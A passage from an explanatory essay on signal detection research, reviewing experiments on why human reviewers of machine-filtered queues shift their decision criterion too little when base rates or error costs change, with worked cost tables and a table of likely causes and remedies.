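The two sets of base-rate figures are closer than they look. Healy and Kubovy's students were already a little strict when half the heights were men's. If their criterion at the lower base rate is instead measured from the neutral point, as in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the students in the first experiment went 46% of the way. The dots task also showed a reminder of the likelihood on screen for every decision, while the students had to remember an announcement for 40 decisions in a row. A working queue is more like the students' task, and its reviewers may get no announcement.

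Zheng and colleagues could not calculate a criterion for people whose hit rate or false-alarm rate was exactly 0 or 1, so each comparison includes about 170 to 195 people. Some of the people excluded may have followed the message almost every time. If so, the typical shift was somewhat larger than the table shows.

The messages in the dots task also slightly overstated the base rate. The side described as three times more likely was correct on 66% of the trials with that message, instead of 75%. The best shift for the true rate is about 60% of the best shift for the stated one, so participants moved further than the true rate justified. They received no feedback, and their criterion was the same in the second half of the experiment as in the first. An operator who announces a base rate should make sure it is right, because reviewers without feedback may keep using a wrong one.

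An experiment closer to factory work also suggests that people adjust too little, though it gives no fraction. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998), ten people examined numbers printed on computer-generated images of chips and accepted or rejected each chip, under various defect rates and payoffs. Of five mathematical models of their decisions, the best fit was one in which people weigh probabilities and payoffs sensibly but adjust too little.

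Moving the criterion may also make it less steady. In Healy and Kubovy's task with easier heights, d′ fell from 1.42 to 1.18 when men became rarer, although the heights overlapped no more than before. Healy and Kubovy suspected that students were less sure where to put the criterion and so placed it differently from one case to the next. Zheng and colleagues also measured a lower d′ when a message pushed people away from neutral, and the drop was larger for likelihoods than for rewards. A small fall in d′ after an operator switches on a filter may therefore come from reviewers trying to adjust their criterion.

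### Weaker evidence leaves a larger gap

Reviewers should rely more on the base rate when the case itself tells them less. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow this principle. Participants saw a small striped patch for a twentieth of a second and judged which of two overlapping categories its tilt came from. Before each block of 320 trials, the researchers told participants whether one category would make up 25%, 50% or 75% of the patches. The researchers also varied the contrast at random over seven levels, from nearly invisible to very clear.

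To check that participants had learned the base rate, the researchers occasionally asked them to divide 99 cents between bets on the two categories. Participants bet more on the more common category. They also correctly moved their criterion further when the patch was faint. But they did not move it far enough, and the gap between their criterion and the best one grew as the contrast fell. Autistic and non-autistic participants showed the same pattern.

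A larger shortfall on hard cases doesn't prove that people make a smaller fraction of the shift, because the best shift grows as d′ falls. Someone who always goes three-quarters of the way will therefore end up further from the best criterion when d′ is lower. If positives make up a quarter of the cases and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is 0.73 for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and 2.20 for one with a d′ of 0.5. Going three-quarters of the way leaves the first reviewer short by 0.18 and the second by 0.55.

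Healy and Kubovy's averages fit fairly well with people making a constant fraction of the best shift. The groups judging easier and harder heights had average d′ values of 1.30 and 0.41, yet both made about 15% of the best shift. An operator can reasonably start by assuming the same fraction for easy and hard queues. The operator can then expect a larger gap in c where the cases are hard, as they often are after a filter.

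### A machine label on every case

Reviewers of a filtered queue know that the software did not clear any of the cases in it. The closest laboratory equivalent is an automated aid that labels each case positive or negative and leaves the decision to a person. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) proposed the standard model of how people use such an aid, and *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it in full. In this "contingent criterion" model, people use a lenient criterion for cases labeled positive and a strict one for cases labeled negative, as in Meyer and Kuchar's analysis.

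Suppose that half the cases are positive, the aid labels 93% of both positive and negative cases correctly, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. A positive label then multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 0.93 ÷ 0.07, or 13.3, not far below the 18 in the running example. A person with a d′ of 2 should use a criterion of −1.29 after a positive label and 1.29 after a negative one.

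*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment by McCarley's group, shows how to calculate a person's overall hit rate when an aid labels the cases. It is the average of the person's hit rates after positive and negative labels, weighted by the share of positive cases that receive each label. The same calculation on negative cases gives the overall false-alarm rate.

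| Person with a d′ of 2, aid that is 93% accurate | Share of decisions that are correct |
|---|---|
| Person ignores the aid | 84.1% |
| Person sets the two criteria half as far apart as they should | 92.8% |
| Person always obeys the aid | 93.0% |
| Person uses the best two criteria | 94.7% |

A reviewer who moves their threshold half the distance does much better than one who ignores the aid, but no better than the aid could do alone. Of the four strategies, only moving the full distance lets the reviewer's own judgment improve on the aid.

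Bartlett and McCarley review earlier work in which people using an aid often did worse than the aid would have done alone. They also cite three studies, including Elvers and Elrif's, in which people moved their criterion in the right direction after each label but by less than the model prescribes.

In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results with seven strategies for combining two opinions, ranging from the best possible one to crude rules such as flipping a coin whenever the person and the aid disagree. People's performance came closest to the two least efficient strategies. It made no difference whether the aid gave only a verdict or also indicated how strong its evidence was. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*,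 a conference abstract about a similar aid, adds that two people combine their judgments much more efficiently than a person and a machine do.

Poor results don't show which mistake people are making. As Bartlett and McCarley point out, anyone who tends to agree with the aid will look more lenient after positive labels and stricter after negative ones, even if they never move their threshold. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, using a task in which people judged numerical readings. They fitted three models: people shift their threshold too little, people obey the aid on some trials, or people switch at random between these two strategies. The third model fitted best.

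Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, had 127 people do a detection task with and without an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. People always fell short of the best strategy, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. Both conditions call for a larger shift in threshold, so an operator should expect the biggest shortfall from a strong filter that leaves hard cases.

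More realistic tasks don't necessarily make people more efficient. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports that people searching luggage images with an automated aid were far less efficient than people doing abstract detection tasks.

Unlike a filter, these aids showed participants both positive and negative labels, often in quick succession, so each decision came with a reminder that some cases deserved more suspicion than others. Reviewers of a filtered queue see none of the cases the software cleared and may not know how selective it is, so they have less reason to shift their threshold than the participants did.

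### What a partial shift costs

In the running example, reviewers receive 900 positives and 4,950 negatives, and their d′ on these cases is 2. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 20, both here and in the table. Reviewers who used the best criterion before the filter start at 0.80 and should move to −0.65.

| Share of the best shift | Criterion (c) | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
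|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 379 | 178 | 7,750 |
| A quarter | 0.44 | 258 | 372 | 5,540 |
| Half | 0.08 | 160 | 697 | 3,900 |
| Three-quarters | −0.28 | 90 | 1,173 | 2,970 |
| All | −0.65 | 45 | 1,789 | 2,690 |

The first half of the shift saves about 3,850 units and the second half only about 1,210. The final quarter saves just 280 and adds more than 600 false alarms. An operator with a limited training budget should therefore start with the reviewers who have hardly moved, and need not worry much about those who have already moved three-quarters of the way.

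If reviewers don't shift their criterion at all, the organisation will catch fewer positives with the filter than it did without it. Reviewers judging all 100,000 cases at the old criterion would have caught 579 of the 1,000 positives. With the filter, they catch 521 at the same criterion, because the filter clears 100 positives before reviewers see them. They need to move about 12% of the way to the new criterion to catch 579 again. They catch 740 if they move halfway and 855 if they move all the way.

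Moving only halfway to the best criterion adds more to the total cost when cases are harder to tell apart. If the reviewers' d′ were 1 instead of 2, the total cost would be about 4,550 at the best criterion and about 7,840 if they moved only halfway to it. The difference would be about 3,290 units, compared with 1,210 for reviewers with a d′ of 2.

The totals also assume that reviewers actually lower their cut-off. The random obedience that Tikhomirov and colleagues found can produce a similar change in c with much less benefit. Suppose reviewers know that the filter has selected these cases, approve its choice without looking in one case in five, and judge the rest at the old cut-off of 0.80. Their hit rate rises from 58% to 66%, and their false-alarm rate from 4% to 23%. These rates give a c of 0.16, which looks like 44% of the best shift. But the total cost is still about 7,190, whereas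 actually lowering the cut-off to 0.16 would reduce it to about 4,220.

The difference is in d′, which appears to fall from 2 to 1.16 because reviewers flag one case in five without using any evidence. If c moves towards the target while d′ drops sharply, an auditor should check whether reviewers are still examining every case.

### Too strict and too lenient at the same time

When positives are rare, the same reviewer can be too strict by one standard and not strict enough by another, because the standards weigh misses and false alarms differently. People who search for tumours or weapons are considered too strict when these are rare, because they miss too many. In experiments on base rates, however, people don't become strict enough.

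In the earlier example, the phishing reviewer's queue held 100 phishing messages and 900 harmless ones, and the reviewer had a d′ of 1.97 and a criterion of 0.49. The table compares that criterion with the best criteria under two views of how harmful an error is.

| Criterion (c) | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Cost if a miss counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, best if all errors are equally bad | 55 | 16 | 71 | 1,116 |
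| 0.49, the reviewer's own | 31 | 63 | 94 | 683 |
| −0.41, best if a miss is 20 times as bad | 8 | 253 | 261 | 413 |

If only accuracy matters, the reviewer is too lenient and makes 23 more errors than necessary. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the same reviewer is too strict and causes 270 more units of harm than necessary. The criterion of 0.49 is right only if a miss is about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who says that reviewers are too strict or too lenient is therefore also making a claim about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

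The dots experiment suggests why people end up between the two targets. Locke and Robinson explain that base rates and payoffs have separate effects on the best criterion, and that these effects add up. In the phishing queue, the rarity of phishing calls for a stricter criterion, while the harm from misses calls for a more lenient one. Zheng and colleagues' participants made about three-quarters of the ideal shift for likelihoods but only about a third for rewards. If reviewers gave rarity three-quarters of its proper weight and payoffs 35%, they would settle at about 0.3. That is too strict for an organisation that fears misses and too lenient for one that counts all errors equally. This estimate is rough because the experiment tested only ratios of three to one and never changed likelihoods and rewards together.

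The same reasoning applies to a filter that makes positives more common. With these weights, reviewers in the running example would start at 1.20 instead of the best criterion, 0.80, because they give too little weight to misses. After the filter they would move to about 0.1, but the best criterion would be −0.65. Despite this large move in the right direction, their distance from the best criterion would grow from 0.40 to 0.76. With a filter that makes positives rarer, the two errors partly cancel, because reviewers start out too strict and then fail to become strict enough.

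## Finding out why the move falls short

Two reviewers can stop halfway to the best criterion for different reasons, so an operator needs some idea of the cause before choosing a remedy. One may not know that the filter has made positives more common. If so, a short announcement could be enough. The other may know the new base rate exactly but refuse to flag a case that looks harmless, and repeating the base rate will not change that.

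Ignorance of the base rate is the easiest cause to check. The operator can ask reviewers what share of the queue they think is positive. But ignorance cannot be the only cause, because the students in Healy and Kubovy's study knew the exact mix and still moved their threshold only a small part of the way to the best one.

### Misweighed probabilities and costs

People may know a probability and still treat it as less extreme than it is. Prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles, describes this with a curve that inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones. *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (Ackermann and Landy, 2015) uses a version in which a person treats odds of k to 1 as if they were k^γ to 1, and a reward of V as if it were worth V^α. Ackermann and Landy took 0.5 as a reasonable starting value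 for γ and 0.65 for α, based on earlier studies.

A reviewer with a γ of 0.5 would respond to a filter with a likelihood ratio of 18 as if the ratio were √18, or about 4.2. Since the best shift depends on the logarithm of the ratio, this reviewer would shift exactly half as far as they should. That is a plausible size for the shortfall, but under the same values people should respond better to rewards than to base rates, and Zheng and colleagues found the opposite.

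Ackermann and Landy tested the idea by measuring each person's distortions separately. Their subjects made 400 choices between gambles, such as a 10% chance of $50 or a 90% chance of a smaller prize, and received the outcome of one gamble they had chosen. The same people then looked for a faint striped patch to the left or right of a central point, while the researchers varied how likely each side was and how much it paid. Ackermann and Landy used the gambling choices to calculate the best criterion for each person, given that person's distorted view of probabilities and money. If distortion were the whole explanation, people would have used this criterion, but they were not close to it.

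People's criteria could instead be predicted from how steeply their expected gain rose as they began to move away from neutral. The prediction was better when Ackermann and Landy calculated the gain from each person's distorted values rather than the real ones. They concluded that people estimate how much they stand to gain by moving, and do not look for the point where moving further stops helping.

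This would leave people with weak evidence especially far from the best criterion. Suppose a quarter of cases are positive and both errors are equally bad. The best criterion is then four times as far away for a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 as for one with a d′ of 2, but the first small step towards a stricter criterion improves accuracy only about 1.6 times as fast. Fazioli and colleagues' results with faint patches fit this pattern. Healy and Kubovy's averages do not, because their groups with easy and hard heights moved about the same fraction of the way to the best criterion.

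### A mistaken picture of the evidence

A reviewer who thinks the evidence is stronger than it is will also shift the criterion too little. In the running example's queue there are 5.5 negatives for every positive, so if both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is 0.85, where an impression is 5.5 times as common among positives as among negatives. Suppose a reviewer takes every such ratio to be its square. An impression that is actually 2.3 times as common among positives will seem 5.5 times as common, and the reviewer will put the criterion at 0.43. Before the filter, the same mistake would have put it at 1.15 instead of 2.30, so the reviewer makes half the best shift.

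Kubovy proposed this explanation in 1977. He had asked people to sort numbers into two overlapping categories and then to estimate the probability that a number belonged to one of them. Their estimates were too extreme, as the explanation requires.

A year later, *Kubovy on "A possible basis for conservatism in signal detection and probabilistic categorization tasks"* (Dusoir, 1978) pointed out several errors in the argument and some data that contradict it. Someone who misunderstands the evidence should fall equally short whether the base rate or the payoffs change, because the evidence is the same in both cases. Dusoir cites two people whom Galanter and Holman tested under both kinds of change at about the same time. His figures imply that one of them moved 37% to 56% of the way from neutral to the best criterion when base rates changed, but only 16% to 31% when payoffs did.

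Dusoir also found a flaw in Kubovy's experiment. Kubovy had inserted other estimates between participants' own judgments to influence them. In nearly all sessions, these estimates tended to be less extreme than the true probabilities, and participants may have exaggerated their own judgments in reaction. Kubovy's explanation may still be true of some reviewers. An auditor can check by asking reviewers for a probability with each verdict on cases where the correct answer is known. A reviewer is overreading the evidence if the cases they call 90% likely to be positive are positive only 70% of the time.

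### Matching the base rate

Some people may use probability matching, which means calling cases positive about as often as positives occur. With a d′ of 2, a reviewer who does this would have a criterion of about 1.46 when 1% of cases are positive, and about 0.56 when the filter raises that to 15.4%. This shift is 62% as large as the optimal shift. Several other causes could produce a shift of that size, so an auditor could not identify probability matching from the size alone.

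Matching is distinctive in predicting that the consequences of errors should have no effect. Zheng and colleagues' participants moved their thresholds when one correct answer earned more than the other, so they were not simply matching. Koehler and James report in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* that some researchers see matching as a sophisticated response to uncertainty, while others see it as a failure of people's rules of thumb.

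### An unsteady criterion

When a reviewer's criterion varies from case to case, the measured shift is smaller than the true one. The variation acts like extra noise in the evidence and shrinks the measured c and d′ in the same proportion, so it could halve c only if it also halved d′.

A wandering criterion can explain only part of the shortfall. Among Healy and Kubovy's students with the easier heights, d′ dropped by 17%. If wandering caused the whole drop, students aiming at the best criterion would still have appeared to make about 83% of the best shift, far more than was observed.

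### The last part of the move earns little

People who learn from results may stop short of the best cut-off because moving closer to it hardly improves those results. Busemeyer and Myung describe this kind of learning as hill climbing, in which people adjust a cut-off and see how the results change. Near the best cut-off, the results change so little that it is difficult to tell which direction is better.

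Suppose a reviewer in the running example learned the truth about every case and could compare the old and new criteria on the same cases. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it would take about 230 cases for the benefit of the first quarter of the shift to reach two standard errors, a common standard for telling a real difference from chance. The benefit of the final quarter would take more than 5,000 cases, nearly the whole queue, to reach the same standard.

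Missing the best criterion reduces accuracy less when cases are harder to judge. If a quarter of cases are positive and both errors are equally bad, a criterion that falls short of the best one by 0.5 lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points at a d′ of 2, but by only 1.4 points at a d′ of 1. Learners should therefore end up further from the best criterion when d′ is low. By the final blocks, Healy and Kubovy's students who judged the easier heights had indeed moved a larger share of the way to the best criterion than those who judged the harder ones, though the groups were small.

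Zheng and colleagues gave participants no feedback, yet the participants still moved their threshold too little. A flat payoff curve near the best threshold cannot explain this shortfall, because that explanation depends on people learning from their results.

### Accuracy against cost

Reviewers may not be pursuing the same goal as the organisation. Bohil and Maddox propose that people who are told to earn as much as possible also want to give correct answers. When only the base rate changes, the same criterion maximises both earnings and accuracy. When one error costs more than the other, earning more means being wrong more often, so people settle on a criterion between the two. This would explain why Zheng and colleagues' participants shifted their criterion further when likelihoods changed than when points did.

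The compromise should favour accuracy most when the evidence is weak, because maximising earnings then lowers accuracy more. If both categories are equally common but a correct answer on one pays three times as much, the criterion that earns the most lowers accuracy from 84% to 81% at a d′ of 2, and from 69% to 61% at a d′ of 1. Bohil and Maddox fitted models to people's decisions and found that people did put more weight on accuracy when the categories were harder to tell apart.

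The researchers also changed the feedback. Participants usually learn what they would have earned by giving the correct answer, but nobody can answer correctly every time when the categories overlap. When the feedback instead showed what an ideal decision-maker would have earned with the same evidence, people put less weight on accuracy, and the weight kept falling with practice. This is stronger support than the models alone, because changing the feedback changed people's priorities.

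Because of this conflict, an auditor who measured only the filtered queue could not tell a reviewer who has under-shifted from one who has had the wrong priorities all along. In the running example, the filter lowers the criterion that maximises accuracy and the one that minimises cost by the same amount. A reviewer who always settles midway between them would move from 1.55 to 0.10, which is the full best shift, but would be too strict by 0.75 both before and after. A reviewer who started at the best criterion and made only half the shift would end up at 0.08.

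### Reluctance to set the evidence aside

Green and Swets offered another explanation in their 1966 textbook. They suspected that an observer in a perception experiment would feel irresponsible giving answers he could just as well give by "turning his back on a visual signal". Kantner, Vettel and Miller tested this in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015) by making the evidence almost worthless, so people would lose very little by ignoring it.

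University students studied 70 computer-generated figures and then tried to tell them from new ones. The figures looked so alike that students in the first experiment called 51% of the old ones old and 46% of the new ones old, a d′ of about 0.13. In one task, the researchers told them that either 70% or 30% of the figures in a block were old, and advised them to go with the majority whenever they were unsure. With such poor evidence, the best criterion is more than six standard deviations from the midpoint, which in practice means giving the majority answer every time and being right 70% of the time. The students' average criteria imply that they were right about 58% of the time, or 62% if they received feedback after each answer.

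In another task, the students imagined that they were on a security patrol, looking for suspicious people they had seen earlier. In some blocks, their main instruction was to avoid missing anyone suspicious. In others, it was to avoid accusing the innocent, because guards would hunt down and probably injure anyone they identified. Students could have avoided every serious error by identifying everyone in the first kind of block and no one in the second. Without feedback, they missed 31% of the suspicious people in the first kind and accused 39% of the innocent people in the second.

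In the first patrol experiment, feedback increased the share of suspicious people that students missed by about 10 percentage points in the blocks where misses mattered most, even though each miss brought a reprimand. Only 30% of the people were suspicious, and Kantner and colleagues think the feedback taught students that suspicious people were rare, so they guessed "innocent" more often to be right. In a second experiment, where half the people were suspicious, feedback reduced misses.

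The second experiment also paid students 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 20 cents for a serious error. If the evidence is worthless, someone who gives the safer answer 80% of the time earns an average of 3 cents per case, and someone who always gives it earns 5. Every additional safe answer raises the average by the same amount, so the gains did not level off as students came closer to always giving it. They still made serious errors on roughly 30% of the relevant cases without feedback and 20% with it. They were not matching the base rate either, because half the figures were old and a student who matched would have made these errors almost half the time.

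In the last experiment, 91 students did two patrols, one of them without studying anyone first. For that patrol, the researchers told them that their equipment had failed, that a person's appearance revealed nothing, and that only the type of patrol could guide their answers. On average, they still missed at least 32% of suspicious people when misses mattered most, and accused at least 24% of innocent people when false alarms mattered most. Some said afterwards that they had judged by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on". But 16 students eliminated at least one kind of serious error, compared with two in the ordinary patrol. Thirteen of the 16 had done the ordinary patrol first, so doing the task with evidence may have made them more aware that it was now missing.

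Most of the other proposed causes can't easily explain these results. In the patrol without study, students did not need to estimate a base rate and had no memory evidence to misunderstand. Kantner and colleagues also think it unlikely that a criterion could vary enough to produce so many errors. They conclude that people would rather try to be correct than follow a rule that is right on average.

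The students in the experiments were in an extreme position because they had to ignore the evidence almost entirely. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 only has to combine useful evidence with the base rate, which may be easier to accept. But professional reviewers often have to justify their decisions, and a radiologist can do that more easily by pointing to a shadow on a mammogram than by citing a base rate. The experiments show that this reluctance exists and that small payments do not remove it, but not how much of a professional's shortfall it causes.

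### Two biases behind one criterion

The explanations so far assume that a change in the base rate affects only where the reviewer puts the cut-off. But it might also alter the reviewer's impression of a case. Signal detection theory cannot distinguish these two possibilities, so Trueblood and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*, used a model that accounts for how long people take to decide.

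The diffusion decision model describes a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and drifts until it reaches one of them. A response bias moves the starting point closer to one boundary, so the person favours that answer before seeing the case. A stimulus evaluation bias changes the drift instead, because the person reads every case as somewhat more positive, or more negative, than before. The starting point matters most in quick decisions, whereas the effect of a biased drift grows for as long as the person looks. Researchers can therefore use the pattern of errors at different response times to tell which bias is present.

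Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, simulated reviewers who had either only a response bias or only a stimulus evaluation bias. A signal detection analysis showed a change in the criterion for both, so that change alone cannot identify which bias is present. Trueblood (2019), in *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making*, argues that a change in the criterion but not d′, which earlier researchers found when targets were rare, does not justify their conclusion that rarity has no effect on how people perceive images.

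People in the experiments judged whether each white blood cell was a blast cell, an abnormal cell associated with acute leukaemia. One group of 39 students saw blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts, and learned the proportion before each block. Another 57 students began with blocks containing 50% blasts, then switched to 10% or 90%. Nineteen laboratory professionals from a medical centre judged 160 images with 50% blasts, then 640 with 90%. Students missed more blasts when blasts were rare, and students and professionals raised more false alarms when blasts were common.

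To separate the biases, the researchers used a neural network to estimate the odds that each image showed a blast. In their model, an image's drift was a weight times the logarithm of these odds, plus a constant that could change with the base rate. The constant measured the stimulus evaluation bias, and the starting point measured the response bias. Students showed mainly a response bias, as if they had decided to give the more common answer more often. Professionals showed mainly a stimulus evaluation bias, so the same cell seemed more like a blast to them when blasts were common.

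A separate analysis by Trueblood fits this difference. It replaced each answer with the same person's majority answer to similar images, which should remove random errors but not consistent ones. With seven similar images, this raised students' accuracy from 71% to 77% at a base rate of 75%. For professionals, it lowered accuracy from 90% to 84% at a base rate of 50% and barely changed it at a base rate of 90%. Trueblood takes this as a sign that the professionals' errors were more systematic, although people who are already right nine times in ten have less to gain from any correction.

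The finding about professionals rests on 19 people, none of whom saw a queue in which blasts were rare. Professionals can also have a response bias. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts and novices*, a cue that the next image was probably a blast moved the starting point slightly for both students and pathologists. A filter that labels each case might therefore affect professionals differently from one that changes the share of blasts without labeling cases.

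Two reviewers with the same c can thus need different help. A response bias will show most when a reviewer is rushed, and Trueblood reports that time pressure makes both novices and experts decide on less evidence. A reviewer whose reading of the images has changed will lean the same way even with plenty of time. Telling reviewers to flag more or fewer cases directly addresses a response bias, but a reviewer whose reading has changed may need to compare cases with reference images whose true labels are known.

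More than one of these causes can affect the same reviewer. Some signs in the table are easier to interpret with measurements from before the filter was introduced.

| Cause of the shortfall | What an operator would observe | Kind of remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the base rate | Reviewers give the wrong share of positives when asked | Announce the rate and keep it up to date |
| Misweighing probabilities or costs | Reviewers know the rate but make a similar fraction of the best shift for weak and strong filters | Give them a calculated target |
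| Overreading the evidence | Cases they call 90% likely are positive much less often | Practice at estimating probabilities, with answers |
| Matching the base rate | The share of cases they flag equals the base rate, whatever errors cost | Set a flag rate that reflects the costs |
| Unsteady criterion | d′ falls, and the same case gets different verdicts on different days | Reminders and reference cases |
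| Flat payoffs | Reviewers with feedback move quickly at first, then stop near the target | Often none, because little is lost |
| Preferring accuracy to lower cost | Reviewers are equally far from the best criterion before and after the filter | Feedback that counts costs instead of errors |
| Reluctance to set evidence aside | Reviewers know the rate and costs but will not act on them without visible signs | Let software combine their ratings with the base rate |
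| Changed reading of the images | Ratings of the same image change with the base rate, even without time pressure | Comparison with labelled reference images |

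## Judging whether reviewers will learn the new rate

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told people the base rate. An operator who switches on a filter may not tell reviewers the new rate, in which case they have to learn it from the cases themselves. Whether they can depends largely on feedback about which of their answers were right.

### When reviewers learn the truth about every case

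In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) changed the base rate without telling participants, but gave them feedback after every answer. Eleven people, including one of the study's authors, saw an ellipse for 0.3 seconds on each trial and judged from its tilt which of two overlapping categories it came from. A tone and a colour then showed the correct category. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone had a d′ of about 1.5.

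Participants first practised on 200 ellipses, with both categories equally common, and then judged 800 more. Every 80 to 120 trials, the share of one category jumped to a new value between 20% and 80%. Participants knew the share might change, but not how often or by how much.

In another version of the task, participants turned a line before each ellipse appeared to show where they would put their cut-off, so the researchers could track it from trial to trial. The cut-off followed changes in the base rate, but it also kept fluctuating while the base rate stayed the same.

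Norton and colleagues compared many explanations of this behaviour, from a criterion that never moves to an ideal statistician who works out when the rate has changed. The fixed criterion was not the best explanation for any participant. The one they favoured has people keep a running average of recent outcomes and blend it with a fixed expectation of 50%:

running estimate = α × latest outcome + (1 − α) × previous running estimate

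rate acted on = w × running estimate + (1 − w) × 50%

The latest outcome is coded as 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. α determines how fast old outcomes fade, and w is the weight a person gives to experience. People then use the best criterion for the blended rate. In the ordinary task, α averaged 0.17 and w averaged 0.58. An outcome lost about two-thirds of its influence within roughly four to seven trials, although the base rate stayed the same for about 100 trials.

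A more flexible model, in which people look for sudden changes but hold wrong beliefs about them, fitted the data equally well. Norton and colleagues prefer the running average because it is simpler.

In the running example, the filter raises the base rate from 1% to 15.4%. Once the running estimate has settled near the true rate, a reviewer who follows this rule acts as if the rate were 0.58 × 15.4% + 0.42 × 50%, or about 30%. Before the filter, the same reviewer treated 1% as about 22%. The odds the reviewer acts on rise by a factor of 1.55 instead of 18, so c moves by −0.22, which is 15% of the best shift of −1.45.

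| Change in base rate | Rate the reviewer acts on | Share of the best shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20%, as in the experiment | 50% to 33% | 52% |
| 8% to 47%, phishing reports | 26% to 48% | 43% |
| 20% to 5.9%, moderated posts | 33% to 24% | 29% |
| 1% to 15.4%, running example | 22% to 30% | 15% |
| 0.76% to 2.2%, mammography | 21.4% to 22.3% | 5% |

Only the top row lies within the range that Norton and colleagues tested. The other rows are extrapolations, and they show that the rule would serve reviewers badly when positives are rare, because the fixed 50% far outweighs any small rate. The planning figure of half the best shift also comes mostly from experiments with base rates between 25% and 75%, so it may be too high for a queue with much rarer positives.

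The extrapolation depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers are pulled towards 50%. The participants had practised with equally common categories, and Norton and colleagues acknowledge that this practice may have created the pull towards equal rates. A reviewer who has spent years on a stream with 1% positives might be drawn towards 1% instead. With the same weight on experience, this reviewer would act as if the new rate were 9.3% and make 80% of the best shift in threshold.

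If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer starts at the best criterion, the weighted total of errors in the queue would be about 6,350 after 15% of the shift and about 2,860 after 80%. The experiment cannot show which figure is closer for experienced reviewers, because its participants practised at only one rate.

A memory this short would also make the criterion unsteady. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 treats both errors as equally bad, and the running estimate equals the true rate of 15.4%. The best criterion is 0.85 throughout, but the rule gives 0.24 if the next case is positive and 0.48 after five negatives in a row.

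When participants set a line instead of choosing a category, the weight on experience rose to 0.74, which would give a predicted share of 24% in the running example. Misjudging probabilities or having a wrong picture of the evidence should cause the same under-shift in both tasks, so these causes alone would not explain the difference. Norton and colleagues suggest that people may have matched the base rate when choosing categories, which they could not do when setting a line. The less explicit feedback in the category task could also have left people less certain and made them rely more on their fixed expectation.

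### How quickly reviewers learn and how long it lasts

Other experiments suggest that people draw on a longer run of past trials. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually lowered the share of displays containing a target from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then raised it again over the next 500. People's criterion followed the rate but lagged behind it, as if it depended on the last two to three dozen trials. Their d′ did not change.

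The two estimates of memory differ less than they appear to. When Norton and colleagues fitted a running average without the fixed 50%, α fell to 0.04 in the ordinary task, or a memory of about 25 trials. A person's estimate can stay near 50% either because they average over many cases or because they distrust an average of only a few, and the data do not clearly distinguish the two.

Even 30 cases are too few when positives are rare. In the mammography example, 30 consecutive examinations would include no cancer 80% of the time in the full stream and 51% of the time after the filter. A radiologist who judged the rate from the last 30 examinations would often see no difference, even if they learned the true result of each one immediately.

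Some learning lasts much longer. For *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) ran an online experiment in which people judged whether pictures showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, with melanoma in either 20% or 50% of them, and people received feedback on every answer or on none. Nobody told them the rate. The 803 participants could do up to four blocks a day for six days, and after exclusions Wolfe could compare 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

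A block with feedback affected the criterion in the next block. People were stricter after a block with 20% melanoma and more lenient after a block with 50%, even if the next block gave no feedback. These effects were small to moderate, but they were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and they did not appear to fade when hours or days passed between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the criterion in the next block.

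If people relied only on the last few dozen cases, the effect should have disappeared by the second half of the next block. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact, such as the capital of Sweden, that people don't forget within hours. People may combine a quick impression of recent cases with an expectation that forms more slowly, as Norton and colleagues also propose. Wolfe's results suggest that this expectation can change too. This makes it more plausible that experienced reviewers are drawn towards the rate they know rather than towards 50%.

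It also means reviewers may bring a criterion from training into the queue. Airport screeners, for example, probably train with feedback on bags in which threats are fairly common, then move to a checkpoint where threats are rare and feedback is scarce. Wolfe cautions that nobody has shown whether the effect carries over from training to real work, or from one task to another.

### When reviewers get no feedback

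When positives are rare, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Levari and colleagues found the opposite, that people widen a category as examples of it become rarer, and named this prevalence-induced concept change. In their main experiment, people judged dots on a scale from purple to blue, and the share from the blue half gradually fell from 50% to 6%. Without feedback, people began to call more of the in-between dots blue. The same happened when the share dropped suddenly, and when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals.

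In their later experiment with coloured dots, Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback explains the contradiction. They showed people 200 dots, half of them from the blue half of the scale, then 400 with only 10% from that half, without announcing the change. Each person did this once with feedback on every answer and once without. The drop in blue dots led the 51 people analysed to call fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results. But people who had already done that task with feedback stayed strict when the feedback stopped, rather than widening the category.

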